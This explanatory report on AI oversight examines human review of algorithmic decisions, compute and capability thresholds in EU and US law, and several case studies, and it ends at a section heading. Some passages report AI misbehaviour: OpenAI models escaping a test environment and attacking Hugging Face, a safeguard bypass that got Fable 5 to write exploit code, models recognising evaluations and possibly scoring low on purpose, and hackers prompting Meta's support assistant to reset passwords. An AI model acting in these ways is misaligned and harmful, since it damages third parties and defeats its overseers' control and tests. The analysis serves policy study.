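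How much people rely on AI varies with the profession and the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. It contrasts them with the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who relied little on AI and mostly trusted themselves. A single legal rule for "human review" would have to cover both groups.

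Following advice selectively may be worse than distrusting it generally, because selective use can hide prejudice behind an apparently neutral system. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

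A similar pattern appears in American courts, where many judges see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies from several places in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people. Judges also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. These judges plainly held the legal authority to decide, but using it did not make the outcomes fairer.

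### Clerks, police officers and social workers

Poland's job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Some of the data came from a computer-based interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. The software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

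Officially the profile was advice that a clerk could refuse. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks overrode it in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors. The labour ministry had wanted staff to have the final say, but it had also wanted more standardised decisions, and overriding the software worked against that.

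The clerk's discretion mattered more because jobseekers could not question or appeal their profile, and anyone who refused profiling lost the status of an unemployed person (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022). By the reasoning in SCHUFA, 99% agreement would suggest that the profile was in effect the decision. The government eventually moved to scrap the system.

Police officers in London overestimated how reliable live facial recognition was. According to research that Green cites, they judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Unlike the Polish clerks, they were not simply short of time or afraid to disagree.

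Some reviewers do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare staff who received erroneous risk scores, and Green, who is generally sceptical of human review, acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a medical trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't, and a statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't pasting in the chatbot's assessments in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in one.

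### What a low override rate can show

According to Green, European and British data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This concern is reasonable, but people should agree often with a system that is nearly always right.

Let $a$ be the share of a system's outputs that are right, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and $f$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then:

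$$\text{override rate} = (1-a)\,d + a\,f$$

A perfect reviewer has $d = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the expected override rate equals the system's error rate. In 1,000 cases, this reviewer would make 10 overrides if the system is right 99% of the time and 200 if it is right 80% of the time. The table adds imperfect reviewers and assumes that every case has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

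| Reviewer of 1,000 cases | 99% right: overrides | 99% right: final errors | 80% right: overrides | 80% right: final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides 1% of cases at random | 10 | 20 | 10 | 206 |
| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly overrides 2% of right outputs | 26 | 24 | 136 | 96 |
| Catches every error and nothing else | 10 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Ten overrides of the 99% accurate system could come from a perfect reviewer or from someone picking cases at random, but ten overrides of the 80% accurate system would show poor review, because they could correct at most ten of its 200 errors. A low override rate is therefore evidence of poor review only if we know from another source that the system makes many more errors than reviewers override. In the Polish case, the clerks' lack of time and fear of supervisors are better evidence of poor review than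 the 1% override rate.

The third reviewer in the table is fairly careful, yet more than doubles the errors of the better system. Small mistakes about right outputs add up when nearly every output is right. Under the table's assumptions, review reduces errors only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For the 80% system, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. For the 99% system, the ratio must exceed 99. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports research that fits this pattern, in which adding a person to check the AI made performance worse where AI alone did better than people. The inequality weights all errors equally, though. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more damage than wrongly granting one, a reviewer who catches most wrongful refusals may be worth having even if total errors rise.

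An office judging a reviewer therefore needs to know $d$ and $f$ separately, as well as whether the final decisions are right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) show how to measure this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 real cases to 101 US radiologists. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers counted how often the radiologists' answers matched the model's when the model was right and when it was wrong.

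Radiologists matched the AI's wrong answers most often when it gave a ranked list of diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave the same answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figure was 25% to 31% when the AI gave only a diagnosis, and about 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning. Some of these radiologists may have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The result counts against the old American rule that favoured software offering a list of options.

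Step-by-step reasoning also produced the most accurate diagnoses, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Some of that advantage came from the model, which was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

An office can't usually run an experiment like this on live cases, because it doesn't know which outputs are wrong. It could mix in some test cases with known answers, or have a second person decide a sample of real cases without seeing the output. A very accurate system makes too few errors for ordinary records to show how often reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches six of the ten errors in 1,000 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 30% and 85%. Planting errors in test cases every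 day may make reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, others require that a person keep discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Meaningful oversight generally has three parts: the reviewer is allowed to override the system, understands it and considers other relevant information. California's later test of human involvement has nearly the same parts.

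Green argues that none of these parts reliably improves decisions. People who are allowed to override algorithms often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and in one study people trusted explanations that had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Even people who consider other information tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. For example, judges and law students who saw a risk score in simulated cases gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

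His second argument is that when policymakers believe in the safeguard anyway, an agency can adopt a faulty system that the public would otherwise reject, because a human reviewer makes it look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. The agency can then take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame the reviewer for its failures.

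After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers' investigation. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders chose to give them a tool with that record.

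Green thinks a court can make the same mistake as an agency. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is useless. This is slightly too simple, since a score could reasonably tip a few close cases without determining the rest. But the court had no good way of knowing that this score had made no difference, because people often don't notice how such advice affects them.

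Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it as planned. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. If a system is too inaccurate to use without constant overrides, the agency should improve or drop it.

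The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this proposal. Green's claim that oversight can't rescue a weak system is too general, because whether it can depends on the reviewers. The fairly careful reviewer in the table more than halves the errors of the 80% system, and the child-welfare staff show that such reviewers exist. Green himself calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. He is more convincing when he says that even perfect review can't justify a system whose purpose is unjust, since reviewers would only make that system more accurate.

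### What makes review work

Defenders of human review can reply that most failures come from bad conditions, which an office could change. The usual proposals are more time, better training, information that doesn't come from the system, and accountability, but the evidence that they help is uneven.

Reviewers need **time**, since nobody can check a file without reading it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The Polish clerks worked under those conditions, and people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another might too. But more time alone isn't enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes for each case and still lost 14 points because of bad advice.

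Training probably helps, but it has limits, since every participant in the same trial had been trained and the loss still occurred. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the loss would have been larger without training. Green accepts that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but cites research finding that it doesn't eliminate them. Training may do more to help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points to recent work in which physicians seemed to gain more from language models after training in AI.

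**Independent information** has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a warning system with 72 physicians who had AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

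The warning shows physicians where to look, which is more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But it works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. It also gives those models some influence over the decision, so the physicians' better score is not due purely to better human judgement.

A simpler option is to have people make up their own minds first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming a judgement. Green also cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of algorithms. An office that did this would have a record of each official's initial judgement, which would make the system's influence much easier to measure. However, it would lose most of the time that the software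 was supposed to save.

**Accountability** can make people either more or less willing to disagree with an automated system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable. But the Polish clerks also felt accountable, and it made them less willing to disagree, because they expected trouble if an override later looked wrong.

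Doctors may have a similar reason to go along with AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, American laypeople and German physicians judged a fictional doctor more favourably for accepting an AI recommendation that matched standard care. When the recommendation was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to their judgment. So a doctor worried about being sued has little to gain by overriding the system, at least when its advice is conventional.

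According to Green, some agencies require officials to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval each time they override the system. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice for a busy official. An agency that wanted honest review could also ask officials to give reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with the system.

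## How do capability thresholds work, and how well do they track danger?

A capability threshold attaches duties to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for, so it works the same whether or not anyone reviews the system's output carefully. Lawmakers and developers set these thresholds either by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model or by testing what the trained model can do. Counting is cheap and fairly objective but only loosely connected to any specific danger. Testing is more direct, but it costs more and can give the wrong answer.

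### Counting the arithmetic

A simple formula gives a model's approximate training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and $C$ is the total training compute in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to change the parameter takes about four more operations, which gives the factor of 6.

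The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would put the model in the EU's top tier, but well short of the $10^{26}$ FLOP needed to fall under California's frontier-model law, SB 53.

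For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give an estimate six times the threshold.

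The formula also covers only the main training run. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the AI Act's preamble adds the computation used to generate synthetic training data. These stages have no equally simple formula, so a regulator depends on the developer's records.

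### What a developer must do above the line

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

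In the two American states, the compute line identifies a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties apply only to large ones.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
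| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, and register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Providers in the EU can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a provider to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. But following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following official technical standards would. The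 European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

California's legislature wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The new law mostly requires disclosure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. New York then made its own law more like California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed the agreed amendments in March. One amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue indicates whether a company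 can afford compliance but doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a model far above $10^{26}$ FLOP and still have only the lighter duties of publishing a report on each model and disclosing critical incidents.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration under New York's RAISE Act opened in November and that the attorney general has announced a unit to enforce it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

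These laws also address what a model does after release. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the model has to contribute in one of a few specified ways, which include giving expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon and carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a model's report must also state its intended uses. But neither the intended use nor the degree of oversight affects whether the law covers the model.

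### Autonomy as a capability

The European Commission can also designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, number of users, level of autonomy and access to tools. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

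This makes the two ways of grading AI more alike, but autonomy here mainly means what the model can do without help. A clinic that requires a doctor's approval for every drug order limits its software's decision authority but doesn't change the model's autonomy in the Annex XIII sense. Access to tools is less clear-cut, because the model's developer may supply some tools and its customers others. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

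### Thresholds that developers test for

Developers have set thresholds of their own, which depend on what a model can do and not on how much computation went into it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, defines a "High" level for three kinds of ability:

- In biology and chemistry, the model gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.
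- In cybersecurity, it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.
- In AI research, it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Under that version, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the higher Critical level, it needs them even during development.

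Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) shows how such a test works. The company gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it added protections against theft of the model and against questions about such weapons.

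SB 53 gives these voluntary thresholds some legal force. A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow the framework it publishes. The compute line therefore determines who has to set tested thresholds, but the developer chooses where to set them and can comply by meeting undemanding ones. It can also move them later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

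### The threshold in Washington

In 2026, the US federal government started to build its own test-based capability threshold. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing.

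Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models the company had released that week, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

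The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If this is right, the evidence behind the controls didn't show any ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers could repeat the comparison.

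Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. But it opposed making such government vetting of access a permanent norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the administration reportedly cleared the models for a broad launch.

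The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but has not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public doesn't know where the threshold lies, which models exceed it or who the trusted partners are. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the framework's text and records of its legal basis, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document that appears to be the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

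Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He explains his reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that although no single step created a licence, a company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to provide for disclosure and court review when it does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the programme as de facto licensing.

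Others worry that the order is too weak. Three days after it was signed, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order described a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

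"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to these two companies in June and July. It is less certain that the government has a licensing system, since two cases under pressure don't establish a settled practice and the document that might describe such a system is secret. The secrecy also makes planning harder, because a developer can't plan for a classified benchmark without asking the government, whereas it can estimate whether it will pass $10^{26}$ FLOP before it buys any chips.

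### Why compute and ability drift apart

A compute threshold tracks ability well only while developers get about the same results from the same amount of computation, and they keep getting more. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model trained at the EU's line $t$ months after the law's publication would perform like an older one trained with

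$$10^{25} \times 2^{t/8}\ \text{FLOP}$$

By December 2026, 29 months after the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, a developer could reach the ability that the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP originally stood for with about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the compute. This estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be anywhere from 4-fold to 56-fold. They also measured how well models predict text, not how well models help with an attack.

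The two models from the start of this section, though now old, are consistent with a large effect. DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1, and only the Llama model was above the EU's compute threshold. By DeepSeek's own figures, the two scored about the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%), and DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead on a set of mathematics problems (90.2% against 73.8%).

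Some of DeepSeek-V3's skill at mathematics came from *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a US mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead scored 47%. The EU counts the computation used to produce such examples as training compute, but it is far less than the computation needed to train the model that produced them. Someone who can get enough answers out of a model above the threshold may therefore be able to build a fairly capable one well below it.

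Developers and users can also improve a trained model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues stopped a model from finishing early by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. Its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%, with no change to the model. That is only about two more correct answers out of 30, but other ways of improving a trained model have larger effects. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most improved results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

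Training compute also doesn't reflect a model's filters or who has access to it, and how much a malicious user could do with the model depends on both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so their training compute is identical. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

### What a test can miss

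Testing avoids these problems by examining the model itself, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. They have a few weeks and a particular set of tools. After release, thousands of people try other prompts and connect the model to better software, and some of them will find abilities the testers missed.

Rare successes are also easy to miss. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 attempts. Its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a good chance of succeeding at least once:

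$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can recognise a success. The second assumption is reasonable for a cyberattack, where the code either works or doesn't, but much less so for a biological weapon.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to come from a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The study didn't show that the models hid anything, and a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. But a developer can't assume that a low score reflects a model's real ability if the model might have had a reason to score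 low.

Tests can overstate danger too. Participants in Anthropic's trial wrote a plan but did not have to grow or handle anything. Turning a good plan into a working weapon may still be hard, particularly for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

A model that passes its tests can still become dangerous if a user gets around its filters. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for how serious such a bypass is. It scores how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The first criterion seems the most useful for regulators as well, because it compares a model with what an attacker could already use. The Amazon report would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's comparison holds up.

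Finally, testers look only for the dangers they have thought of. The executive order's benchmark covers cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses could fall below it.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits that purpose because a developer knows the figure before training begins, outsiders can partly check it, and calculating it costs almost nothing compared with a biological weapons trial.

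Nobody trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP by accident. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about what Nvidia's widely used H100 manages in practice, would need 69 million hours to do that many, so it takes 100,000 such chips about a month. Universities and most start-ups can therefore be sure they are exempt without hiring a lawyer, which they couldn't if the law applied to models with "dangerous capabilities".

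Hooker (2024) is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. Heim and Koessler's answer works well for harmless models that the filter catches, since unnecessary testing wastes money but does little other harm. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't send them for testing.

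The EU is better prepared than the American states for a model that is trained with little compute but turns out to be dangerous. The Commission could designate such a model under Annex XIII. SB 53 provides no comparable power, so California would have to change the law before its frontier rules could apply to one.

Governments can also change the thresholds. The Commission may amend the $10^{25}$ figure, or supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, without new legislation by Parliament and Council. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also exclude more of the capable models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute. Lowering it would have the opposite effects. In California, the Department of Technology must review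 SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027.

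## Which harms does each approach catch, and which does it miss?

No compute threshold, however low, would cover a harmful program that required no training. The Australian government ran such a program, Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. It had great authority over people's money and almost no capability. In July 2026, two OpenAI models with no authority over anyone attacked another company during a test. Adding a third case, in which capability and authority were both fairly high, and a fourth, in which both were low, makes a reasonable test of the two approaches.

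### Robodebt

Robodebt was a program to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a year. The program divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove it, which sometimes required payslips several years old. From 2016, the system could raise a debt without an official checking the calculation.

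Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount all year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so the program assumes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, she seems to have received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights:

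$$13 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{13{,}000}{26} - 100\right) = 2{,}600$$

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the government demands A$2,600.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), a class action, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019, the government had already conceded in another case that income averaging alone could not establish a debt.

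A capability rule would have missed the harms of Robodebt. The program used no training compute, and tests for dangerous abilities would have found nothing because its calculation was a division by 26. A rule based on decision authority does better only if it covers ordinary software. The EU's AI Act lists the reclaiming of public benefits as a high-risk use, but its definition of AI may leave out programs that apply fixed rules. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. A program like Robodebt in the EU would probably have counted as making solely automated decisions with legal effects, so the government would have needed a law that authorised it and provided safeguards.

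Robodebt is an extreme case, but simple software often influences important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the models used in a broad set of fields are mostly simple regressions, which add up a few weighted factors. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases.

### An attack during a test

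OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models could exploit vulnerable software (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, though Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more.

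Nobody had given the models any authority over Hugging Face's computers. There was no customer, no intended purpose to classify and no decision for a person to review. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have helped, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Frontier-model laws fit the case better because they apply to the developer whatever it does with the model.

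California's law still missed the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered it below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report a model's autonomous behaviour within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to make it stricter.

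The compute threshold worked in this case because it covered OpenAI. The fault was in the list of events that a covered company must report, and a legislature can fix that list without changing how the law classifies models.

### A chatbot that could reset passwords

In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through the AI support assistant that Meta had introduced on Facebook and Instagram to automate customer service and account recovery. With basic text prompts, they got the assistant to link existing accounts to new email addresses and reset the passwords. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents, reports that the victims included the retailer Sephora, a senior member of the US Space Force and the former Obama White House. Some accounts ended up with pro-Iranian messages on them, and others were for sale on messaging platforms.

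The assistant had considerable authority, since a password reset takes effect immediately and can lock out the owner. It was also fairly capable, because it could act on open-ended requests in ordinary language, though that does not prove its model exceeded any compute threshold.

Neither approach catches this case very well under current law. Customer support is not among the AI Act's listed uses, and resetting a password is not a decision about someone's credit, job or housing. Frontier-model laws might cover the model inside the assistant, but the catastrophes they define involve dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Older law is more useful, since the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data reasonably secure whether a clerk, a script or a language model handles the password resets.

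Meta could have prevented the thefts by training the model to be harder to fool, or by limiting the assistant's authority, for instance by having separate software send a code to the old email address before any change. Limiting its authority would have worked even if the hackers could get the model to output anything they wanted.

### Software that takes dictation

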